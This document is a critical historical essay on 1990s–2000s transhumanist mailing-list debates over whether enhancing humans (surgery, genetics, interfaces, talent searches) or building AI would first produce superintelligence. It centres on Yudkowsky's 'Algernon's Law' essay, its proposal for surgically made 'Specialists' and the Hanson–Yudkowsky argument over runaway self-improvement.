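# Enhancing individual humans as a path to superintelligence: the SL4 and transhumanist debates and what became of them

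## The idea and the mailing lists that argued about it

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Most writing on the subject is about artificial intelligence (AI). A smaller debate is about whether brain surgery, genetics, implants, training or a search for rare talent could produce superintelligent humans. That debate took shape in the 1990s and early 2000s on internet mailing lists for transhumanists, people who believe that technology can and should extend human capacities. They disagreed about whether enhancement could work and whether it should come before AI. Some of them later founded organisations that study the dangers of AI, where they returned to the question of enhancement.

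### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits Good with the first clear statement of this idea.

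Good was writing about machines, but his premise about designing minds also applies to people if enhanced people turn out to be better at enhancement. Jason Resch made the human version explicit in a thread that the cryptographer Wei Dai (2010) began with *everything-list and the Singularity*. Resch imagined scientists finding genes that affect intelligence and developing a drug that raised the whole population to Newton's level, and asked whether the next discovery about intelligence would then take more time or less. He was answering a poster called Skeletori, who had objected that self-improvement is a trial-and-error search through a vast space, and that such searches bring diminishing returns, with long plateaus between bursts of progress.

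Both can be right. Suppose the first round of improvement brings a gain *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*). It grows without limit only if *r* is 1 or more. Resch's drug shows that a second round might come sooner, but not that the total would keep growing without limit. The length of a round also matters. Software might revise itself in hours, whereas a person enhanced as an embryo needs about twenty years before doing any research.

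The word "singularity" has a separate history. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs, by which he seems to have meant ever faster ordinary technical progress. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) tied the word to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used it to mean the point at which minds smarter than human begin to drive events, and after which ordinary forecasting fails. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

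In 1998 members of the Extropians list, the main transhumanist mailing list of the decade, debated Vinge's claim and disagreed about how completely forecasting would fail. The economist Robin Hanson collected some of their messages in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. One contributor thought the popular comparison between a human facing a posthuman and an insect facing a human was too simple. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans is a poor guide to what humans could understand.

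According to AISafety.info, an introductory guide, people who work on AI alignment now seldom speak of a "singularity" because writers have used the word so inconsistently. Writers still use "intelligence explosion", but mostly for AI that takes over the work of human researchers, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

### Amplifying people instead of building machines

Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. He thought all but the biological route depended largely on better computer hardware.

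Vinge gave the name "Intelligence Amplification" (IA) to work on networks and interfaces, in contrast to AI. Later writers used the term more broadly, for any method of making existing or future humans more intelligent, whether by biology, implants, tools or training. Vinge hardly touched the biological route, though the idea was much older. According to Bostrom, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that genetics would be used to make people taller, healthier and smarter. An early detailed proposal from the mailing-list transhumanists came in 1996, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote an essay around what he called Algernon's Law, the claim that any simple, major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

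Vinge thought IA was very likely a much easier road than pure AI. He argued that in humans the hardest development problems "have already been solved", and that building on ourselves should be easier than first working out what we are and then building machines to match. Much of the work was also under way without anyone recognising it as IA. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. His recommended projects included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and software that would let a group of people think better than its members could individually.

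Vinge's own figures for direct links to the brain were less encouraging. A channel of even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and because people learn flexibly, the electrodes might not need exact targets. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of vision and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing pathways would be harder still. Vinge suspected that the electrodes would have to be present while the brain was forming, and he proposed experiments on animal embryos, from which he expected no early success. The argument that IA is easier is therefore weaker for changes inside the skull than for tools outside it, because those changes would require much of the knowledge of the mind that IA was supposed to let engineers do without.

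Vinge hoped that IA would also be safer but admitted he could not show it. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans competitive, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one developed from a human mind.

He also distinguished two meanings of "superhuman". "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, perhaps a million times faster than ours. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind with a higher quality of thought. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at a single human insight. Anyone who proposes to enhance people has to specify which kind they mean, since thinking faster or tiring less easily does not necessarily make someone think more deeply.

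The phrase Vinge adopted was already decades old. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, attributed "intelligence amplifier" to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and, after some hesitation, accepted it for his own programme. Engelbart, an engineer who later helped to invent interactive computing, wanted to make people better at solving complex problems. He observed that an educated adult is already heavily augmented by artifacts such as pencils and computers, language, methods of working, and training in the use of all these, so he aimed to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools.

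One of Engelbart's examples was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copied any passage the user swept it over. Easier copying would make it practical to rearrange drafts. The writer could then keep track of a more complicated argument, which would justify more elaborate files and procedures. To see the same effect in reverse, Engelbart's group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and he asked what would have become of commerce, government and long calculations in a civilisation with no better writing tool.

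Engelbart insisted that none of this implied any attempt "to increase native human intelligence". The amplified intelligence belonged to the system, and the brain stayed as it was. Nobody needs an operation, and anyone willing to learn a good method can use it. But the approach is limited because, on Engelbart's analysis, every process in the system breaks down into steps that either the person or the artifact performs, and better tools do not improve the steps that remain in the person's head. The schemes for surgery, genetics and implants discussed on the mailing lists aimed to improve those steps.

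### The Extropians list, SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Their movement was somewhat libertarian and had a strong faith in technology. Bostrom, who knew the movement at first hand, judged that the Institute's mailing list was perhaps more important than its conferences, and that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He counted Hanson, the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, the programmer Hal Finney and Alexander Chislenko among its thoughtful regulars. He also conceded that the quality of the posts on transhumanist lists varied, "putting it mildly".

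The list once admitted only paying members, and nobody archived its early years, as Harvey Newstrom explained in an exchange with Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*. Yudkowsky, who had thought the list began in 1996, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. There may well have been earlier arguments about enhancement that are now lost.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky, who wanted something more practical, announced a restricted list for people who meant to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians list as the new list's parent and reported that Extropians complained of too little discussion of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list's charter ruled out personal improvement techniques, along with philosophy and ethics, and referred such questions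 back to the Extropians.

SL4 followed within a year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top level of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for reactions to future technology. That level stands for the Singularity and its consequences. *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explains that a person's level depends on what no longer shocks them rather than on what they have heard about. Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone used the scale for what fascinated them instead, and joked that New Agers belonged around minus three because pyramids could still impress them. The name served as an entry requirement for the list, since members should be able to discuss superhuman minds without first having to get over the idea.

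The membership was still mixed. In March 2000 a subscriber forwarded a newspaper report in which Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies might bring humanity close to extinction within two generations. Greg A (2000) replied, in *washington post article*, with a plan to extend human control of the universe using automation from the company where he was chief executive. Dai was also a member and had long exchanges with Yudkowsky on the list.

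The third was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The Institute's original purpose was to speed up the development of AI, and according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its focus on the risks dates from 2005. People were already concerned about the risks before then. In April 2001, Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky on the Extropians list to publish his designs. He argued that there was a chance, a few per cent at best, that publishing them would decide between an early Singularity with "Friendly AI" and a later one with an unfriendly kind. "Friendly AI" meant AI whose goals are reliably good for humans, and the problem of building it is now usually called alignment.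 The Institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

The three bodies remained closely linked. Replying to Tymes's message, Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, referred Extropians to the SL4 archive for discussion of the Institute's plans. SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002 on the Extropy Institute's server. Yudkowsky (2002) announced it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, signing as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. He warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. Yudkowsky, the chief critic of enhancement, thus set the rules of a main forum for the debate while working for an organisation committed to the AI side. Enhancement still had defenders on SL4.

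Both lists faded as discussion moved to blogs. In 2010 Dai reported spending most of his online discussion time on LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky effectively owned, and by 2011 readers were proposing to close SL4 for good. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More met again online to debate the future of AI.

### What an IQ score can express

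Participants often stated their hopes in IQ points, but the scale does not extend as far as they needed. An IQ score is a rank within a population. Test makers give the test to a sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the unit of spread, of 15 points. A score of 130 is therefore two SD above average. It does not mean 30 per cent more intelligence, because the scale has no zero point.

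The bell curve determines how rare each score should be. The last column multiplies those shares by a world population of about 8.3 billion, treating everyone as one population with one average.

| Distance above average | IQ | Share of people above it | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |

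A sample of 2,000 people will contain about 45 who score above +2 SD, enough to rank them against one another. It will most likely contain nobody above +4 SD, and test makers would need to test more than 300,000 people to find ten. Even if they tested everyone alive, they would find only a handful above +6 SD. Scores that high are extrapolations based on the assumptions that the bell curve keeps its shape where nobody has checked it and that the test has questions hard enough to tell its best candidates apart.

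The difficulty is worse for a mind beyond every human, because a rank among humans cannot show how far ahead of them it is. Someone who speaks of an IQ of 300 is assuming that intelligence keeps increasing in equal steps beyond the highest person measured, and is no longer describing a position in a population. Geneticists do use large SD figures when they add up the predicted effects of many genes, but these totals are model forecasts, and no one has observed a person at the far end of the predicted range.

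### Three aims that the debate ran together

People who spoke of enhancing humans "to reach superintelligence" could mean three different things. Some wanted a person who *is* superintelligent, altered so far that the intelligence explosion would begin in a human mind. In *>H: Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) mentioned the question of whether the "seed Power", the superhuman mind from which later ones would grow, should be a human or an AI. Others wanted a person *able to build* superintelligence, a designer skilled enough to start Good's intelligence explosion in a machine. Others wanted a person *wise enough to make it safe*. Good's argument left room for such a person, because he said the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

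The aims require different amounts of enhancement and different qualities. A superintelligent person must exceed the entire human range, so evidence that enhancement stops at the level of the greatest known scientists would rule that aim out. Enhancement could still produce a builder, who may need only a talent that already occurs, though very rarely. It is harder to say how much enhancement wisdom about safety requires. Such wisdom takes the technical ability to see how a design could go wrong and the patience, which IQ tests don't measure, to leave a working design unused. A programme that raised ability faster than judgement would produce builders before it produced people with that wisdom, and so bring the danger nearer.

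A brilliant designer, or someone wise enough to make a superintelligence safe, can affect the outcome only by finishing the work before other people build one.

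## 1996–1999: Algernon's Law and the proposal for surgically enhanced specialists

Yudkowsky's first plan for getting there in time was to operate on people's brains to make them better designers. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced two new web pages to the Extropians list on 18 November 1996. One was a call to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other, *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. In it, he warned that simple enhancements of intelligence have hidden drawbacks, then proposed accepting some of them on purpose. He wrote the essay in a week and revised it in February 1999.

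On 2 December 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that he had already "cracked" intelligence amplification. He ranked practical enhancement ahead of nanotechnology, faster computers and AI, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. In his plan, enhanced people would do that design work, and he expected the method to take about two years if done properly.

### The evolutionary argument

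The law is named after Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgeons raise the intelligence of a mouse, Algernon, and then of a man, Charlie, and both lose what they gained. Yudkowsky thought Charlie should have foreseen this, because if a simple operation could make people smarter without drawbacks, the same change would long ago have appeared as a mutation and spread.

That reasoning depends on four premises, and Yudkowsky spelled out mainly two of them. He held that the human brain expanded recently and fast, so most of its mental machinery is young and few of its parts depend on one another too heavily to change. He also held that all the major mutations open to it have already happened. The brain is therefore at a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves much, and evolution can add little beyond a slow rise in average intelligence and some protection against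 insanity. The third premise is that intelligence helped our ancestors to have surviving children, since otherwise a mutation for it could have appeared and vanished even if it had no drawback. The fourth is that a mutation could have had the same effect as the proposed operation. If all four premises hold, a simple change that greatly increases intelligence must harm reproduction on balance, because otherwise everybody would already have it.

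Algernon's Law concerns reproductive fitness and leaves open whether the enhanced person is worse off. The announcement to the list stated the law for any simple enhancement of the human mind, but the definition in the revised essay covers only "major" enhancements of intelligence, which leaves room for small gains.

List members soon attacked the premise that the useful mutations had already happened. Clark (1996), in *Algernon's Law ?*, conceded that one point mutation, a change to a single letter of the genome, was very unlikely to bring a dramatic gain without a downside. But he thought the argument failed completely when a gain required two mutations. Natural selection cannot tolerate a step that makes things temporarily worse, as removing a worn tyre does before the new one is fitted, so if the first mutation is even slightly harmful, it disappears before the second arrives.

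Hook (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, pointed to the nautilus, whose eye works like a pinhole camera. Almost any slightly curved piece of translucent tissue would serve as a lens, yet the nautilus has none, presumably because of how its embryo develops. Finney (2002) added that humans have had little time to evolve. They have been a separate lineage for perhaps a million years, or 50,000 generations, which he compared to about six years for bacteria that divide every hour.

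A rough calculation suggests that Finney's objection is weak against one-letter changes with large benefits. Suppose 100,000 children were born in each of his generations, each with about 70 new mutations, for a total of 350 billion. The genome has three billion letters, each of which can change in three ways, so every possible one-letter change would have occurred about 40 times. A change that gave its carriers 10 per cent more surviving children has nearly one chance in five of spreading each time it appears, so it would almost certainly have spread. The objection is much stronger against anything that needs two particular changes together, because there are billions of times more pairs than single changes, and most pairs can never have occurred in the same person. Hook's objection holds however much time is available, because a lens will never evolve if no small mutation can make the embryo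 grow one.

The premise that an operation has a genetic equivalent also drew criticism. In December 1996 Damien Broderick, a novelist on the list, wrote that Charlie's decline was a plot device, not a law of nature, and that heart transplants work even though they hardly ever occur in the wild. Yudkowsky answered that the law was not absolute and that he mainly meant nobody should expect to put an electrode into a brain and get a superhuman mind. That warning is sensible, but the evolutionary argument supports it only where a mutation could have done what the electrode does, and surgeons can do many things to a brain that no mutation could.

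### The ways round the law

Yudkowsky wrote that people could get around Algernon's Law, though not "by accident", and his essay named several ways to do it. He compared the law to Murphy's Law, which engineers keep in mind without treating it as a law of physics.

Some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors no longer do. Our ancestors needed moderate amounts of every ability, and being the best chess player in the tribe would not have protected anyone from a tiger. A modern society can feed and protect someone with very uneven abilities, and it benefits if that person can solve problems nobody else can. Yudkowsky (1997) gave biological examples in the *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* thread. Larger heads would have jammed in the birth canal, so adding brain tissue after birth might provide a benefit that evolution could not. Neurons that ran twice as fast on eight times the energy would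 once have starved a person, but medicine might now be able to manage the strain.

People can also combine changes that are harmful individually but compensate for one another. Evolution would need aeons to assemble such a combination, because each step has to be beneficial on its own. A designer with fast computers does not face that limit. This was Yudkowsky's version of Clark's point about two mutations, and it is the most open-ended of the exceptions. It is also hard to use, because the designer has to know beforehand how the changes will interact in a brain that nobody fully understands.

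Finally, what is good for our genes may not be good for us. Yudkowsky argued that boredom and burnout are an evolved restraint, not a sign that people have run out of mental energy. People can override temptation for the sake of reasoned priorities, but natural selection cannot ensure that those priorities lead to children, so it has favoured people who tire of projects that don't. Someone with no interest in reproductive success might prefer to remove that restraint.

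Yudkowsky called this kind of change "Reengineering" and thought that removing frustration might produce a tireless worker who never notices that an approach has failed. Certain wasps behave this way. They inspect their burrow before dragging in a paralysed cricket, and if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp puts it back at the entrance and inspects again. One wasp did so forty times. A human would become frustrated and think about what was going wrong. Yudkowsky proposed mapping the emotional system and blocking only the signal by which frustration leads to boredom, which he admitted was far more sophisticated than enhancing a single ability.

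He was more excited about curbing rationalisation, the habit of defending a position because it is one's own. He thought the brain had dedicated machinery for it, since winning arguments helps people whether or not they are right. He believed that a switch to turn this machinery off, or just a light to show when it was active, would work on adults and be reversible. He guessed that it would add as much to intelligence as everything else in the essay combined.

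In May 1997, a discussion of nootropics, drugs meant to improve thinking, led the list to argue about the difference between what benefits a person and what benefits the person's genes. Sandberg considered it very unlikely that a nootropic could have only good effects, and Carl Feynman replied that Algernon's Law ruled it out. Bowling (1997), in *Algernon and Nootropics*, objected that the law concerns only genes. A drug that made him cleverer but left him with fewer descendants would reduce his genes' fitness, which he, as an Extropian, regarded as "a non-issue, if not an annoyance".

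Bowling's logic was right, but Yudkowsky answered that how much it helps depends on the drawback. A drug might make its user lose interest in having children, which would reduce reproduction without harming the user. But that loss of interest would have to be inseparable from the benefit, since otherwise evolution should have produced the benefit without it. A drug might also run into a physical limit, such as head size or energy supply, which medicine could perhaps overcome. Or it might improve one mental ability by weakening another. Yudkowsky thought trade-offs between abilities were the main reason for the law, and Bowling's point fails for these, because a drug that improves concentration but weakens memory leaves its user with a worse memory even if they don't want children.

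### How a Specialist was supposed to work

Yudkowsky's main proposal was to make such a trade-off deliberately and create a Specialist, a person with one mental ability greatly enhanced at the expense of others. In August 1999 he summarised the method as "robbing Peter to pay Paul", meaning that neurons would be diverted from some abilities to another.

The theory behind the proposal divides the mind into modules, each a specific set of neurons that handles one kind of information. Yudkowsky's examples were causal analysis (working out what caused what), combinatorial design (fitting many small functions together to perform a large one) and symbol formation (turning a cluster of experience into a concept). He did not think modules matched everyday categories such as artistic talent. Neurons are "sticky" and cannot process sound one moment and vision the next, but over years, especially in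 childhood, a heavily used module can take over resources from less active ones. Constantly stimulating a module should therefore make it grow.

The module for an ability such as reasoning was hard to find, because recently evolved abilities are spread over the cortex and there is no obvious place to stimulate them. Emotions are much older and often have identifiable centres deep in the brain. Yudkowsky's "Key Hypothesis" was that specific emotions evolved to switch on specific abilities, so a surgeon could stimulate an ability through its emotion. He suggested that despair switches on causal analysis, to find out why things keep failing; frustration switches on combinatorial design, to find a better method; enthusiasm switches on short-term planning; and the joy of success switches on symbol formation, to capture the idea that just worked. He called these pairings tentative and described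 his reasons for them as rationalisations.

Enhancing one ability would impair neighbouring ones. Those that needed similar resources might not get enough of them, and those that produced the same kind of output might fall out of use. The remaining abilities might take on the style of the enhanced one. Yudkowsky thought that a Specialist would probably lose more in total than they gained, since the brain's parts may be tuned to their normal share of resources. He accepted this because humanity needs only one person who can solve a given problem. In January 1997 he also stressed that the method would change how a mind divides up the world rather than speed up its thinking, so the mind would not simply "miss the point a hundred times faster".

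His own arithmetic casts doubt on this. In the 1997 thread he modelled an ability as a search tree, in which each possibility branches into further possibilities. If every point has *b* branches and the search looks *d* steps ahead, the tree needs about *b*^*d* neurons. With two branches and ten steps, that is roughly a thousand. Doubling the neurons adds one step, a gain of 10 per cent. He then took an ability with a million neurons, four branches and ten steps, and doubled its neurons by giving it all those of another ability of the same size. The search gained half a step. In a wide, shallow search of five steps, the same doubling would raise the number of branches at each point from 16 to a little over 18.

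Yudkowsky used these figures to explain why Specialists would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, since one ability vanishes and the other barely improves. But the figures are an equally strong argument against making Specialists at all. To look twice as far ahead, a search needs the square of its former number of neurons. A search that used a million neurons would need a trillion, and the whole human brain has fewer than a hundred billion. The plan can work only if mental abilities do not behave like search trees, or if one extra step is sometimes enough to solve a problem that no one else has solved. The second possibility isn't absurd, but it falls well short of the leap in ability that Yudkowsky promised at the end of the same message, when he asked whether readers would give up half their mind to become the world's greatest designer of program architectures.

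The surgical programme was a series of proposed experiments to fill in the gaps in this theory. Researchers would record people thinking aloud as they solved problems and scan their brains, looking for a pattern of activity that marked the ability they wanted. They would then look for an emotion that produced the same pattern, check that stimulating that emotion's centre in the brain changed how people worked, and try long-term stimulation on chimpanzees before humans. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how much brain scans would help, and that there was "basically no way" to predict the side effects. The essay was not based on any experiments of this kind. The closest evidence he mentioned was research in which currents induced in the frontal cortex made performance worse, which counted against cruder methods. He said he had published the law partly because he feared that some aspiring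 transhuman would try inducing such currents at home.

### Children and consent

Because the brain allocates its resources mostly in childhood, the programme depended on operating on children. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who tried it must have informed consent from the children themselves rather than their parents. Bradbury's *Neurohacking* (1999) quotes him as writing that nobody would let him experiment on eleven-year-olds, "which is where the most good could be done".

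Robert Bradbury, a regular on the list, offered better than even odds that Yudkowsky would be able to operate on adults by about 2010 to 2015. Yudkowsky replied that this would be too late. He said a true Specialist had to start as a child, ideally as an infant, and would be of little use before about eleven and most productive between fifteen and seventeen. That meant a lead time of ten years, up from the two he had spoken of in 1996.

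Children enhanced as infants cannot give their own consent. In August 1999 a contributor to the thread *Gene Therapy & Ethics* argued that Extropians, who claimed to oppose control by parents and medical authorities, should reject any childhood gene therapy that the child did not need to survive until old enough to consent. The same reasoning applies to surgery. Yudkowsky replied that consent depends on understanding what could go wrong, and that some children who had been through enough could understand this. "Infants are a different question," he added, but he did not answer it in that message. Bradbury thought the question of who can consent, and when, was very complex.

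Bradbury and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September. Bradbury would do nothing to children except perhaps correct a legitimate defect, though he thought adults should be free to have a third arm fitted even if the operation worked only one time in ten. Yudkowsky asked who decides what a defect is, and whether he might correct his own children if they lacked the neurology he believed he had. The question is fair, since the line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw, but his programme was clearly not treatment. It would have weakened most of the abilities of healthy infants, largely for other people's benefit and with side effects he said nobody could foresee. Infants cannot knowingly accept unknown risks for a cause, as adult volunteers in early medical trials do, and the surgery would have rearranged their neurons before they were old enough to object.

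Yudkowsky called the dangers of enhancement in general a "necessary risk". A subscriber who signed as "jmc" asked who would make that decision and suspected a conflict of interest.

### Better thinking, cloning and a search for talent

The same subscriber wondered why this needed surgery, since reallocating neurons sounded a lot like learning. Yudkowsky had addressed that in the essay, where he insisted that "neurohacking", his word for redesigning the mind, meant changing its hardware. He wrote that people had been trying out better ways of thinking for two and a half thousand years without getting anywhere, then conceded that science and Socrates counted for quite a bit. He argued that they were still not enough, because changing the contents of a mind does not change the rules by which it works.

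This is a weak argument for operating on a child. If science counts as a better way of thinking, then better thinking has achieved more in recorded history than any known physical change to the brain. Yudkowsky himself attributed half of his problem-solving ability to a few tricks for noticing when he was rationalising, which he had picked up without surgery. He could fairly say that such tricks take constant attention and are hard to pass on. Whether training can overcome those difficulties is an empirical question, and the evidence came later.

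The essay also mentioned two simpler ways to get Specialists, both of which assume that some already exist. One was to clone a known Specialist, though Yudkowsky noted that this would take time and might fail, since the original peculiarity might not be genetic. The other was a "massive hunt" for people who had grown up as Specialists naturally, with brain scans to confirm them. He expected the hunt to cost far more than surgery but said it was entirely legal. It was also the safest part of his plan, because if the theory of Specialists was wrong, the hunt would still find some very talented people, while surgery would damage children for nothing.

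### The one-in-five-million inference

Yudkowsky thought he was a natural Specialist himself. He believed he had an unusual gift for causal analysis and combinatorial design, with matching blind spots, and he called the type a "Countersphexist", after the Sphex wasp. This belief mattered to the plan because it was the closest he came to having a result. He had not enhanced anybody when he told the list in December 1996 that he had a "proven method".

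The inference began with a test score. At eleven he sat the SAT, a college entrance test, in a talent search for seventh-graders. About 8,000 children took part, supposedly from the top 5 per cent of their year in the American Midwest, and he had the second-highest combined score. He put the odds against such a result at five million to one or more. On a bell curve that is about 5.1 SD above average, and it implies

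6,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 1,200 people

at that level or higher in a world of six billion. Yudkowsky argued that a disturbance in any given piece of brain anatomy probably happens at least that often, so a disturbance was an acceptable alternative to ordinary good luck in the genes. He added a second step. So improbable a score "uses up all your improbability", and anything else odd about the same person must come from the same cause. Since there were other odd things about him, he concluded that he was a Specialist.

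The starting figure of one in five million has no sound basis, as Yudkowsky partly admitted. After publishing the first version of the essay, he realised that he had compared himself with the wrong group because he had skipped a grade. Only about 600 sixth-graders had taken the test, he did not know how they had been chosen, and others might have skipped grades too. In the revised essay he called the information "basically useless" and put his score between four and six standard deviations above average. A score at the top of that range is about 30,000 times rarer than one at the bottom. He still used the original figure, though a sample of 600 is far too small to measure such rarity.

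Even a correct figure would not support the conclusion. Yudkowsky acknowledged that about 1,200 people would reach that level through ordinary variation. The chance that a particular high scorer is a Specialist depends on how that number compares with the number of Specialists who score as high. The frequency of brain disturbances does not give the number of such Specialists, because most disturbances do not raise test scores. If the right kind occurred in one birth in a million, 6,000 people would have it, and if one in a hundred of them reached that level, there would be 60 Specialists and 1,200 others. A given high scorer would then be twenty times as likely to be one of the others. If the disturbance were as rare as the score, the odds would be even only if it always produced such a score.

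A rare event also doesn't make a person less likely to have other, unrelated peculiarities. If one person in a hundred has some such peculiarity, about twelve of the 1,200 will have it by coincidence. Anyone who picks enough of their own peculiarities after the fact can show that the combination should occur less than once in six billion people. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem too. He described most of his supporting details as suspect because he had put them into words only after he had the theory.

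His other candidates for natural Specialists were weaker still. They included people with dyslexia, based on an email about a week-long reading programme that claimed a 97 per cent success rate, and children with hyperlexia, who read very early but have trouble understanding speech. Hyperlexia does combine a strength with a weakness, but to support the theory, someone would have to show that early reading took resources from speech comprehension, rather than both having the same cause. Even if natural Specialists do exist, that doesn't show that a surgeon can make one by stimulating an emotion.

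### The disavowal

Yudkowsky gradually abandoned the essay. In June 2002, by then at the Singularity Institute, he restated the law with a "probably" in it and presented it as a way to filter proposals. It ruled out many science-fiction schemes in which raising intelligence is as easy as changing a factory setting, and so helped people find schemes that evolution could not have tried. He now thought that finding a way around the law took only a little extra thought. Finney replied that some fairly simple genetic interventions might then raise intelligence, especially since Caesarean sections and modern medicine can manage drawbacks that would once have been fatal.

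In a 2009 comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky attributed the phrase "Algernon's Law" to a strange phase of his "wild and reckless youth". He said he would rather call it a principle than a law, or cite Bostrom, who had by then published an academic version of the argument with Sandberg. He still believed that upgrading a brain was hard, because each part is adapted to the current state of the others.

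## 1998–1999: Enhanced humans or AI first? The argument on the Extropians list

In 1996 Yudkowsky ranked enhancement ahead of AI, but he changed his mind well before he disowned the essay. On 12 September 1998 he told the Extropians list that he expected AI to cause the Singularity, and that a few Specialists might at most help to write the final code. Software that rewrites itself can go straight from one improvement to the next. Enhancement has to alternate between two stages, in which people develop a technology and the technology then makes people more intelligent. With Specialists, the second stage would take years.

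Yudkowsky also doubted that enhanced people would go on enhancing people. Two days earlier he had written that the first of them would just create AIs, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Joe Jenkins asked why anyone had to untangle the whole brain rather than just the parts an interface would touch. Yudkowsky answered that an interface alone would give people little more than links to a pocket calculator.

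### Whether improvement would feed on itself

Hanson doubted that growing intelligence would run away in either humans or machines. He thought people were picturing a single engineer who makes himself 1 per cent smarter, uses the extra intelligence to do it again, and finds the task no harder the second time. Billy Brown, another list member, replied that no one could tell from the first 1 per cent gain how hard the second would be. The second might be 10 per cent harder, half a per cent harder, or no harder at all.

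Those possibilities lead to very different futures. Suppose the first gain takes a month, and an engineer who is 1 per cent smarter works 1 per cent faster. If the task never gets harder, the second gain takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third takes 1/1.01² of a month, and the endless series adds up to

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months.

In this model, intelligence becomes infinite in less than nine years. If each gain is half a per cent harder than the last, it becomes infinite after 202 months, or about 17 years. If each is exactly 1 per cent harder, every gain takes a month and intelligence doubles about every six years. If each is 10 per cent harder, the first doubling takes more than 350 years. All four cases include feedback, but intelligence explodes only in the first two, where ability grows faster than difficulty.

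Hanson had a reason to expect the difficulty of self-improvement to grow faster than the ability to overcome it. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 27 September 1998, Hanson imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out any one idea more quickly. But it will have tried the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones fail more often and take more effort to carry out. The model applies equally well to a laboratory of enhanced scientists working on enhancement.

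Yudkowsky welcomed the argument and accepted it for a mind at a fixed level of intelligence. He compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. The climber goes all the way up unless a rung is still out of reach after the first few attempts, in which case he will probably hang there until somebody helps. Hanson objected that the people who design the AI also have a list of ideas, for changes to its basic architecture, and will try the best ones first. On 1 October Yudkowsky clarified that he meant changes the AI makes to itself. He argued that a large enough jump in intelligence lets the AI think of a new list, and that the AI is stuck if the jump is too small.

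This answer gives a condition for runaway growth without showing that any real mind meets it. A smarter mind will presumably have new ideas, but they may still be harder to find and carry out than the old ones. Hanson had also asked what the estimate of very fast growth was based on, if not a comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the AI and was describing how he thought it would work, but this was weak evidence because nobody had built it.

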